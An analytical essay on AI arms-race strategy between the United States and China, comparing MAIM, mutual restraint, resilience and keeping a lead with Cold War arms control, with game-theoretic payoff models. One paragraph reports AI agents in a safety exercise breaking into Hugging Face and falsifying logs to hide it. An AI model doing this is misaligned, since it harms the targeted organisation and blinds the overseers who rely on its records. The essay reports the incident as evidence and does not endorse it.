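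Hendrycks and Khoja answer that superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM. They argue that frightened governments would consider sabotage anyway, and would be safer if they had already discussed what would provoke them and had options milder than war. They also reject the RAND researchers' description of the threats as "unilateral and coercive", because they see the bid for total dominance as the real aggression.

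This reply is convincing if leaders will consider attacking each other's AI projects anyway, but much less so if they won't, because the doctrine might then give them the idea. Mazarr says neither government seems to expect a sudden defeat so far: American officials assume they are ahead, and Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as building the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely prepare options for such attacks. That is probably true, but militaries prepare for many wars their governments don't want to fight.

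### The self-defeating race

The fear of attack can also be a reason not to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) criticise Americans who want a crash programme to build superintelligence before China does, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. They accept the main assumptions behind such a programme but argue that these are reasons against it.

Their argument has roughly these steps:

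1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage.
2. States understand this and care above all about their own survival.
3. A state that races therefore gives its rivals a strong reason to attack before it succeeds.
4. The sudden progress needed for a decisive advantage also makes it more likely that the state will lose control of its own system.
5. If it keeps control, the few people in charge of the system will have enormous power over their fellow citizens.
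6. Racing therefore endangers the security and the liberal democracy that it is supposed to protect.
7. Rivals would be better off if they all held back, and each should do so if it is confident enough that the others will.

The United States can't easily avoid the risk of war. If China can steal the results of an American project, the United States won't gain much of a lead, but if the results are secure, China has more reason to attack. Washington could try to hide the project, but data centres, power use and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. China might also hold off because it expected to win the race. Katzke and Futerman point out that this would require a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

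On this view, anyone who expects advanced AI to give one country a decisive advantage should think loss of control more likely and more damaging than other people do, though the view includes no estimate of how likely it is. To dominate every rival, a system would have to outclass all their armed forces and all their AI, which suggests a leap so fast that methods for controlling earlier systems might fail. Loss of control would also do more damage, because a system that could defeat China's military could presumably also defeat America's.

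The threat to democracy follows from the same assumption. The company, project leader or security officials who controlled the system could use it at home, for example to carry out a coup. A race increases this risk because it encourages a government to work quickly and in secret, which leaves little opportunity for public oversight.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence is a trust dilemma, which is another name for the stag hunt. They illustrate it with the following payoffs (A's comes first here, which reverses the order they print):

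| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q to A, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. A should therefore hold back whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11%. If these were the real payoffs, even poor inspection would be enough, and Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be "far from perfect".

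Katzke and Futerman assume that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as one of the worst things that could happen to it, so the payoff for holding back alone should arguably be far below zero. If it is −10, A needs to be about 58% sure that B will hold back before doing the same. If it is −100, A needs to be about 93% sure. As they say, a more dangerous race makes each side more willing to trust the other. But the technology that makes the race more dangerous also makes betrayal more dangerous, which makes each side less willing to trust.

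One of their own examples shows the difficulty. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one, and sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own. Building then carries a 10% risk of disaster and holding back 20%, so a government concerned with its survival builds. It would hold back only if it thought the chance that China would build one was below 10%.

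Katzke and Futerman think the other dangers of racing change this result, and they may be right. If a race also carried an independent 15% chance of a ruinous war, the total risk of racing would rise to about 24%, and holding back would be safer. But nobody can estimate these risks with much confidence, and the two governments will probably estimate them differently.

If a president thinks that his scientists can control the system and that China won't dare attack, he may prefer winning to mutual restraint. He is then playing a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance about China won't change his mind. The model leaves out many such leaders because it assumes that states want only to survive, but they may still hold power. A leader who does prefer mutual restraint must also believe that his rival prefers it and is not secretly building.

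Katzke and Futerman reply that two rational governments could build trust over time and would need inspection mainly to get started. They expect a superintelligence project to be easier to distinguish from ordinary civilian AI than most military AI would be. They also think political will is a bigger obstacle than technology. This may all be true, but if superintelligence is as powerful as their argument assumes, a side that wrongly trusted the other might be unable to retaliate. An agreement would therefore require much more trust than the ABM Treaty did.

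This argument is stronger as a criticism of racing than as a case that restraint is achievable. Anyone who expects a decisive advantage from advanced AI should also expect a serious risk of war and loss of control. But two governments that both see this may still be unable to stop racing.

### Resilient Equilibrium

Supporters of MAIM and critics of the race both worry that one state could make a fairly sudden leap in AI. Mazarr thinks such a leap is unlikely. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and to come much sooner in some fields than in others. Even a brilliant AI system would have to wait for biology experiments to run and factories to be built. If he is right, there will be no single moment at which either the United States or China could impose its will on the other.

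He is more worried about a series of smaller disasters. A terrorist might use AI to design a lethal pathogen or attack a power grid, or an AI system might cause serious harm without anyone intending it. The United States and China could not solve these problems by attacking each other's laboratories.

His alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts. The two governments would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and could also cooperate against dangers both fear, such as biological terrorism. Each would learn as much as possible about the other's progress and about accidents and misuse. The United States would keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make itself less vulnerable by protecting and dispersing its AI facilities, strengthening its power grid and other infrastructure, and training people to cope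 when systems fail.

Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of Cold War deterrence. The superpowers kept the peace because neither could escape retaliation by attacking first, whereas peace under MAIM depends on each side being able and willing to attack first. Resilient Equilibrium is meant to restore the older arrangement. China would gain nothing by attacking American AI if the attack would fail and the United States could still retaliate.

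Other researchers at RAND have made similar proposals. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people.) Their strategy aims neither to win the AI race nor to slow it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds a competitive reason for caution. He argues that countries should judge AI by its benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that handles failures better may gain an advantage in the long run.

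Resilience also has an advantage over threats of punishment, because the victim of a covert attack may not know whom to punish, as Karl Mueller points out in an essay for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). A well-protected data centre is useful even against an unidentified attacker.

The main objection is that protecting AI projects may make rivals more afraid of them. Hendrycks and Khoja had already warned that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would lead to panic and uncontrolled escalation. The comparison with missile submarines is only partly reassuring because a hidden data centre, unlike a hidden submarine, can become more powerful by continuing to develop the system that the rival fears.

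Mazarr would presumably reply that nothing a rival builds in a hidden data centre will be decisive if progress is gradual and both sides stay roughly level. He also concedes that promises alone won't remove much suspicion, and he wants both better intelligence and more openness about intentions. But his measures conflict, because he advises the United States to hide and disperse its AI facilities while learning as much as possible about China's. If China follows the same advice, both governments will know less about each other than they do now.

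The plan also depends on what "level" means. China might well accept a small American lead, but Washington restricts China's supply of chips to keep the lead from shrinking. Mazarr acknowledges that his judgement could change if researchers found a single profound threshold. In that case both countries would have well-protected projects and a strong incentive to cross it first.

Resilient Equilibrium involves much less restraint than it first appears to. Each side would give up attacks on the other's AI, which probably wouldn't work well, and neither would have to stop building anything. This makes the plan easier to adopt. The United States could start improving its cybersecurity and disaster planning now without Beijing's agreement, and would benefit even if superintelligence arrived suddenly. But if the race itself turned out to be the main danger, the plan would do little to slow it.

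### Keeping the lead

Many Americans who accept that superintelligence is dangerous conclude that their country should build it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman). He thought a comfortable lead would give American developers time to make their systems safe. He also thought China would accept limits only once it saw that it would lose, and that the United States should then offer it a deal.

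Others reached similar conclusions that year. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". The following month the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

Judging by the chip controls and Scott Bessent's remarks about keeping the lead, American policy in 2026 looks more like an effort to stay ahead in AI generally than a national project to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman consider this distinction important, and accept that the United States can seek a general technological advantage without joining the race they warn against. Chinese officials may not easily see the difference.

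A large lead in advanced AI can give a country time to make its systems safer. A country two years ahead can spend six months testing a dangerous system and still be in front, which a country only three months ahead can't do. But a lead makes the world safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it, and the companies and officials who worked hard to get it may not be. The leader also has to know how far ahead it is, and may lose the lead overnight if a rival steals its models.

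Critics add that the leads most useful for safety are also the most frightening to rivals. If China believed the United States was two years from a decisive advantage and that China could not catch up, it would have a strong reason to attack or sabotage American projects. If China were only weeks behind, it would have less to fear, but the United States would have no time to spare for careful testing. There may be no lead long enough to allow that testing and short enough not to provoke a rival, at least if superintelligence is as powerful as Aschenbrenner expects.

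One reply is that China may not react in this way. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that Beijing might be happy to let the Americans develop advanced AI first, then copy their work and use it better. It might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. James Fearon argues in the same collection that AGI would not let one well-armed nuclear state safely conquer another, so nobody needs to take extreme measures to be first. These arguments make keeping a lead look less dangerous but also less valuable, because China has less reason to accept American terms if it can follow closely behind or remain safe without catching up.

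The INF Treaty offers some precedent for bargaining from strength, but Gorbachev was trading missiles he could spare. If China faced a decisive disadvantage, it would have to rely on American promises, and Delaney finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind the United States once it was dominant. He mentions the possibility of building AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and that block any attempt to replace them with systems that would help. He thinks the United States might be unwilling to restrict itself that much.

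Washington might still choose to leave China alone. Delaney points out that a state able to defeat any rival could harm itself by doing so, because it would lose trade and might lose cities if a few Chinese missiles survived. This should reassure Beijing somewhat, but probably not enough for it to stop looking for alternatives.

Supporters of a lead also disagree with other analysts about whether speed is dangerous in itself. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the riskiest time is a long period in which states must guess what their rivals have, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in effect that competition is already making companies cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will get worse as AI becomes more capable. Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness, but competitors usually have good reasons to keep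 secrets, and the pressure to do so would be greatest near the end of the race.

People who agree on all these risks might still choose differently between MAIM and an American race. Delaney says the choice depends partly on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time researchers need to make AI safe, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one dominated by America. Supporters of MAIM should want American data centres to stay somewhat vulnerable and away from towns and military bases, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war, whereas supporters of a race should want to protect the data centres and threaten severe retaliation. Both should want better ways to verify an agreement, if only to have the option of making one.

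| Proposal | How fast superintelligence arrives | What each side can see | What the rival wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Fast enough for one state to dominate, but slow enough for others to interrupt | Enough to recognise a dangerous project in time | To avoid domination, even at some risk of war |
| Agreement not to race (*The Manhattan Trap*) | In a sudden leap | Large projects, because they are hard to hide | To survive; it will hold back if it trusts others to do so |
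| Resilient Equilibrium | Gradually and unevenly | A good deal, with enough intelligence work | Not to fall far behind; it has little reason to attack if it feels secure |
| Keeping the lead | Fast enough for a lead to matter, but slow enough for the leader to pause | The leader knows its lead and can protect its secrets | To win if it can, and to bargain if it can't |

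## Does either side believe it can win?

A government that sees no way to win an arms race has a good reason to accept limits on it. One that expects to win would be giving up an advantage, and one that fears falling behind may worry that limits would keep it behind. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it and the Soviet Union could not agree on any limits. In 1972, when each could destroy the other, they limited both their missile defences and their missiles.

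### The Baruch Plan

After World War II, many American scientists and some officials expected a nuclear arms race unless an international body controlled the technology. In March 1946 a State Department committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completed a detailed scheme, which Robert Oppenheimer had helped to write. The committee didn't think inspectors alone could stop a state from using civilian plants to make bombs. It wanted a United Nations authority to own all uranium supplies and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the authority would have spread its plants among several countries, so that none would have a large head start if the scheme collapsed.

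Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American position. Baruch kept the proposed international authority, left more of the mining to private companies, and made enforcement much tougher. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no veto to protect them. He said a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, so there would be little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working.

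Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a plan that reversed the order.

| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| **First step** | Set up the authority and survey uranium supplies, including Soviet ones | Ban the making and use of atomic weapons |
| **American bombs** | Given up once controls work | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| **Control** | The authority runs dangerous plants and inspects or licenses the rest | Two committees under the Security Council, one to share information and one to oversee compliance |
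| **Punishment** | International, with no veto | Under each country's own laws; the veto remains |

The side that moved first would take most of the risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium supplies while the United States still had its bombs. Washington could then back out, having lost little and learned a great deal. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made a similar criticism at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

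Gromyko's plan put the risk on the United States, which would have had to destroy its bombs within months and then hope that the Soviet Union, which had the larger army in Europe, was not secretly building its own.

Smaller steps taken in turn might have helped. A State Department plan of December 1945 had allowed the two sides to begin a new stage before finishing the last one. But the Soviet Union could not take back information about its mines after revealing it. Even if both countries had kept every promise, American engineers would have had experience building bombs, so the United States could have rearmed faster than the Soviet Union.

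Many American officials also thought the bomb was worth keeping. It compensated for an army that had shrunk quickly after the war, and some called it "the winning weapon". They expected their monopoly to last for years. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, later compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. But Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States did.

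Stalin could hardly have expected to overtake the United States quickly, but he had no intention of staying behind. In August 1945 he had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses Stalin's papers to show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely, but it cautions that this doesn't mean they wanted an agreement or thought one possible. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, because Stalin understood that Truman would not give up America's.

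At the end of December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so the plan went no further.

The episode seems to show one government hoping to keep its lead and another refusing to be stuck behind it. But a fairer order of steps might not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think it had more than enough other reasons to fail. The two governments already distrusted each other, Moscow considered extensive foreign inspection a grave danger, and by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda.

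Trager (2022) argues in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that, as a general rule, "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". The failure of the Baruch Plan supports this rule. The agreements of 1972 did limit the two most powerful states in the world, but they mostly restricted weapons that neither could use to win.

### The ABM Treaty and SALT I

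Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, believed that a country defending itself against a large missile attack would lose the arms race. An interceptor could usually destroy only one incoming object, and at most a few. The attacker could put several warheads on each missile and add decoys that the defender's radar might mistake for warheads. If an extra warhead or decoy costs less than the interceptor needed to stop it, the attacker can always restore its ability to destroy the other side's cities for less than the defender spends.

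In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, McNamara said he would gladly pay several times the estimated $40 billion for an impenetrable shield. But nobody knew how to build one, and the Soviet Union would answer an imperfect shield with more missiles. Yet McNamara had lost part of the argument inside his own government, and he ended the speech by announcing a smaller system, officially to protect against China.

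He had also failed to persuade Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, when they met that June in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin objected that defence was moral. He had said in London in February that a defensive system might cost more than an offensive one but would save lives. He also had a practical reason to object. The Soviet Union had fewer long-range missiles than the United States, so a limit on defences alone would have left it behind in offensive weapons and without defences. Kosygin wanted any talks to cover both kinds of weapon.

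By 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. That May, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a freeze on launchers as part of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The freeze reflected a rough balance between two differently built forces.

| Launchers allowed under the 1972 freeze | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based long-range missiles | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
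| Missiles on submarines | up to 710 | up to 950 |

The United States had more bombers, which the freeze didn't cover, and more than twice as many warheads in total. Neither country could expect to destroy enough of the other's weapons to escape retaliation.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on the same day, made sure that missile defences would not change this. It allowed each country two bases with 100 interceptors each, one near its capital and one near a field of missile silos. In 1974 they agreed to cut the limit to one base each. A single American submarine with the new Poseidon missiles could carry about 160 warheads, more than a base could stop even if every interceptor hit its target.

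The two governments did not simply accept that nobody could win. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, proposed a 12-site system called Safeguard in 1969 because he believed American technology could eventually produce a much better defence than the Soviet Union's. The Senate approved funding for the first phase only when Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a 50-50 tie.

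Laird came to support strict limits when he doubted that Congress would pay for more. When Congress seemed more willing, he wanted four American bases for every Soviet one. Later his department proposed that the United States place thousands of short-range interceptors beside its missile silos while the Soviet Union kept only its base at Moscow. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, concluded that the Soviet Union would accept only equal terms.

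Kissinger hoped that an agreement would preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". The treaty let either country leave if its "supreme interests" were at stake, which some American officials wanted in case defences improved. They hadn't given up on winning, but Congress and the Soviet Union had made it look too expensive and too far off to pursue for the time being.

Rough parity therefore helped, but it is hard to say how much. The 1972 agreements also required far less than the Baruch Plan would have. Neither country had to give up its main weapons, and satellites could count most launchers, so neither had to admit foreign inspectors.

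### Reagan's missile shield

Leaders who signed the ABM Treaty were still uncomfortable leaving their people undefended. Two years before the treaty, Nixon had publicly asked whether a president under nuclear attack should have no option but to order the mass killing of enemy civilians. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow. It also began building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, and admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

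Ronald Reagan rejected permanent vulnerability much more openly in a televised speech on 23 March 1983, when he called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics nicknamed Star Wars, paid for research on lasers, particle beams and interceptors in space. Reagan presented it as an escape from a world in which each country's safety depended on its ability to kill the other's citizens.

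Soviet leaders called Reagan's proposed missile shield preparation for a first strike. If the Soviet Union attacked first with 8,000 warheads, a shield that stopped 90% of them would let 800 through, enough to destroy the United States. If the United States attacked first and left the Soviet Union with 300, only 30 would get through in retaliation. That would still be a catastrophe, but the shield would help an attacker far more than a victim. Reagan admitted in the speech proposing the shield that others could see defences as aggressive if a country also kept its offensive weapons.

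His own officials adopted a version of McNamara's test. In 1985 Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, said that the United States should deploy a shield only if it could survive an attack and if adding to it cost less than adding the missiles needed to defeat it. Two years later a panel of the American Physical Society found that scientists would need at least another decade of research to judge whether lasers and particle beams could stop missiles. Reagan had not deployed a shield when he left office in 1989, and the ABM Treaty remained in force until the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

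Reagan's missile-defence programme suggests that leaders put up with vulnerability mainly because they couldn't escape it. The idea of escaping it was popular even when the technology was far from ready. This is a weakness in the shared-danger view, because a government that accepts limits while it can't win may want to abandon them when a new technology seems to offer a chance of winning.

Reagan said he would share his missile shield with the Soviet Union. At Reykjavik in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that the Americans wouldn't even share dairy equipment. It was reasonable to ask whether any country would give away an overwhelming advantage.

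### Why a promise may not be enough

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon showed how two states can fight even though both would prefer a peaceful deal and neither is mistaken about the other's strength. Suppose A and B are dividing a territory worth 1 a year. A has an 80% chance of winning a war this year, but because it is declining while B rises, it has only a 30% chance from next year on. The winner keeps the whole territory for ever, and a war costs each side 2. Let the discount factor δ be 0.9, so an income of 1 a year for ever is worth 10 today.

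If A attacks now, it expects 0.8 × 10 − 2, or 6. If it waits, B can give it at most the whole territory this year, which is worth 1. From next year, war would be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 2, or 1, to A, so B has no reason to offer it more than that. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.9, so A attacks.

Both sides would do better than war if A received 65% of the territory's income every year, which would give A 6.5 and B 3.5. War now would give A 6 and B nothing (0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0). But by next year B could expect 5 from a war (0.7 × 10 − 2), so it would have a reason to demand more than 3.5. A can foresee this, so it doesn't believe B's promise to keep to the split.

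In general, let r₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war now, r₂ its chance later, and c the cost of war to the declining state. The declining state prefers war now when:

δr₂ − r₁ > c(1 − δ)²

This holds as long as fighting later would still be worth something to the declining state. In the example, the left side is 0.43 and the right side is 0.02. If war cost A more than 7, however, A would do better to take the territory's income for one year and get nothing afterwards than to fight. Second-strike forces therefore make preventive war unattractive even if neither side trusts the other's promises.

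Declining powers have often held back from preventive war. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it got the bomb, but Truman did not. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, and the Soviet army could have invaded Western Europe in response. In 1963 John F. Kennedy's officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and raised the idea with Moscow. The Soviet Union wasn't interested, and China tested a bomb the following year. Fearon's model explains why a state might want a preventive war, but that motive is usually not enough to start one.

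Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this reasoning to AI, asking how the United States could convince China and other rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. A public promise is weak reassurance because breaking it might damage the United States' reputation, but dominance could be worth far more. America's leaders and their aims could also change, especially once they had so much power. An aggressive government would have strong reason to make the same promises as a peaceful one until it gained the advantage.

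They still think reassurance could work in practice, because rivals will be unsure what they face. Suppose China's leaders think there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 50% chance that it would then use it to destroy their state. Together these imply a 12.5% chance of disaster. If American policy lowered the third probability to 20%, the chance of disaster would fall to 5%, which might be low enough to make war look like the greater danger. These numbers are invented, but they show how a promise can be useful without being fully convincing. A promise would do much less to reassure a government that was already sure the United States was about to dominate it.

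### A gamble that ends the game

A decisive victory that leaves the loser unable to retaliate also removes the usual reason for restraint between rivals who expect to meet again. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a patient state holds back because the other side can punish it later.

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 a round to a state. It can instead make a grab for victory, which would be worth 10 a round for ever. If the grab fails, the state gets 1 a round for ever, perhaps because it has started a costly arms race. Let q be the chance of success. The grab is the better choice when:

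10q + (1 − q) > 3

So q must be above 2/9, or about 22%. The discount factor doesn't appear in the condition because every outcome lasts forever, so patience raises the value of restraint and of the grab in the same proportion. A state that cares a lot about the future is therefore as willing to gamble as one that doesn't.

Patience can even make restraint less likely. Suppose a grab takes five rounds, during which the state gets nothing, and then has a 30% chance of success. From then on, the state's average payoff is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1, or 3.7 a round, compared with 3 from restraint. The grab is worthwhile if δ⁵ × 3.7 is more than 3, so δ must be above about 0.96. Only a very patient government would wait that long.

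A more painful failure does discourage the gamble. If failure means −20 a round instead of 1, perhaps because it leads to a ruinous war, the condition becomes:

10q − 20(1 − q) > 3

The chance of success must now be above 23/30, or about 77%. The threat of nuclear retaliation had roughly this effect during the Cold War, because a failed attempt to disarm the other superpower would have been far worse than an expensive arms race.

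These calculations assume that holding back is safe. Suppose instead that a state thinks holding back would give its rival a 20% chance of winning, and that the rival's victory would leave the state with −20 a round. Restraint is then worth only 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 20, or −1.6. If racing would prevent the rival's victory and a failed race is worth 1, the state should race even if it has no chance of winning. If a failed race is worth −20, the state should race only if its chance of winning is above about 61%.

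The fear of losing can drive a race that nobody expects to win. But a leader who thinks an AI race could end in war, or in an AI system that nobody can control, needs to be much more confident of success than one who thinks the worst outcome is some wasted money, for whom a modest hope is enough.

### Could AI bring a decisive victory?

In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AI would enable conquest, because a well-prepared nuclear rival would be hard to disarm. An attacker would have to find and destroy almost all of the rival's weapons in one attempt, with no way to rehearse under real conditions. AI might produce better simulations, but there would be no data from past attacks to check them against.

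The rival would also have many ways to respond. It could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, use decoys, and make some decisions at random so that no analysis could predict them. If the attacker built a perfect missile shield, the rival could try to smuggle bombs into its cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon has no good answer to the possibility that AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. But he thinks it is impossible to discuss policy sensibly if one assumes AI could do anything the laws of physics allow.

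This is a strong argument against expecting AI to make conquest safe. It is less reassuring about a sudden leap, because some of the responses would take time. A country can't quickly build new submarines or hide bombs abroad without anyone noticing. Fearon also accepts that AI could weaken states' current forces, and that restoring them could be expensive and dangerous.

Patell and Guest likewise say that it is "not at all clear" that AI could give a country a decisive strategic advantage. The country would have to reduce the damage it expected from retaliation to an acceptable level, and several difficult technologies would have to work together. They worry more that foreign governments will believe in such an advantage and act on that belief. Karl Mueller makes a similar point in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Leaders who think a rival is about to disarm them may attack even if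 the rival can't do it.

A recent incident gives both sides of this debate some evidence. During a safety exercise in the summer of 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. This shows that AI systems can already carry out large attacks on real organisations, which makes a serious cyberattack more plausible. It does not show that anyone could disarm a nuclear power, because a nuclear command system with no connection to the internet is a much harder target than an internet platform.

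### How far apart the two countries are

Published measurements broadly support Chris McGuire's view, reported by VOA, that China is close behind the United States in AI, though such measurements go out of date quickly. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that on a popular ranking based on users' preferences, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023.

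Such comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Laboratories may have better ones that they haven't released, and a country with fewer chips may match a rival's best model but be unable to run as many copies.

The value of a seven-month lead is also hard to judge. If some measure of military usefulness doubles every year, a country seven months ahead is about 1.5 times as capable as its rival. If the doubling time falls to four months, the same lead makes it about 3.4 times as capable, and if it falls to one month, 128 times. People who expect AI to speed up AI research can therefore see the present gap as the beginning of a decisive advantage. People who, like Michael Mazarr, expect experiments, factories and armed forces to slow everything down see the two countries as roughly level.

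American officials talk more openly about winning. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and in its introduction Donald Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Trump has also made clear that he doesn't want to share the American lead with China, according to VOA. But most of the plan concerned data centres, exports and the use of AI by business and government, and it did not describe a project to make China's nuclear weapons useless.

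Chinese leaders also see AI as a source of national strength. A 2017 government plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 the government set a target of having new AI devices and agents in use across more than 90% of key areas by 2030. In public, Chinese officials say more about self-reliance and fair access than about dominance. Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. A country that was behind and wanted access to better chips would probably say the same things.

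The public record suggests that both governments want to lead in AI and fear falling behind. It contains little sign that either is planning for a single moment of victory, but governments would presumably keep such plans secret, so this is weak evidence that none exist. The fear of falling behind is easier to see, and it may be enough to keep both racing.

### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence about a sudden advantage would be whether the leading country pulls further ahead as AI does more of the research. A small lead could become decisive if it keeps growing and the rival can't catch up by copying the leader's methods or stealing its models, but it probably won't if rivals keep catching up within months even when research is highly automated.

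Governments could also test the military claims directly. A navy can use new AI systems to hunt its own submarines, and an army can try to find its own mobile missiles. Cyber specialists can attack copies of their own country's nuclear command systems. If these searches and attacks kept failing, officials would have good reason to think that second-strike forces were still safe. If they succeeded, the country would know that its own weapons were vulnerable and might suspect that its rival's were too.

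Neither government would want to publish the results, because a country that could track its rival's submarines would want to keep doing so, and one whose own submarines were easy to find would want to hide that. Each government might therefore learn whether it could win but be unable to convince its rival that the rival couldn't.

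## Can each side check the other without exposing itself?

A government can reassure its rival by letting inspectors in, but an inspector who sees enough of a military base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles has probably also seen how to attack it. In 1951, CIA analysts warned that more thorough inspections would leave Moscow fewer places to hide weapons but would also give away more American secrets.

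Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this transparency-security trade-off the main obstacle to arms control. They think fear of cheating isn't enough to explain why agreements are rare, because states could remove that fear by opening every suspicious site to each other's inspectors. An explanation also has to account for why states usually refuse to do this.

### When spies and satellites are enough

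In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B might build new weapons and state A wants to prevent it. They also divide something valuable, such as territory or influence, worth 1 in each period. In every period, A can offer B a share or start a war or an arms race. B can accept the offer and still spend money on arming in secret. If B succeeds, it reveals its new weapons and A has to offer it more from then on. To prevent this, A can offer B better terms for as long as B complies.

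Suppose B admits no inspectors, so A has to rely on its own intelligence. A deal is possible only if:

δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(Wn − Vp)

- δ is the discount factor, the present value of 1 in the next period.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret effort produces the new weapons.
- τc is the chance that A detects the effort in that period while B is closed to inspectors.
- S is what the two states together save by having a deal, and so the most that A can offer B as a reward for complying.
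- k is what one period of secret effort costs B.
- Wn is what B can expect from a conflict once it has the new weapons.
- Vp is what B can expect if A catches it and punishes it.

The left side is the reward B expects to lose from one period of cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. B loses the reward if the effort succeeds, because A then sees the weapons, or if the effort fails but A detects it.

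As an invented example, let δ be 0.95, λ 0.1, k 0.1 and S 2. The left side is then 0.19 + 1.71τc. If the prize for cheating (Wn − Vp) is 6, the right side is 0.47, and A needs about a 16% chance of detecting the effort in each period. If the prize is 15, the right side is 1.325, and A needs about a 66% chance. With a prize of 6, doubling the speed λ to 0.2 raises the required chance from 16% to about 43%.

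A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons should be easier to check than a total ban because, as Schelling argued, a few hidden weapons matter less when both sides have many. Warships should be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons because their construction is harder to hide.

### When inspectors learn too much

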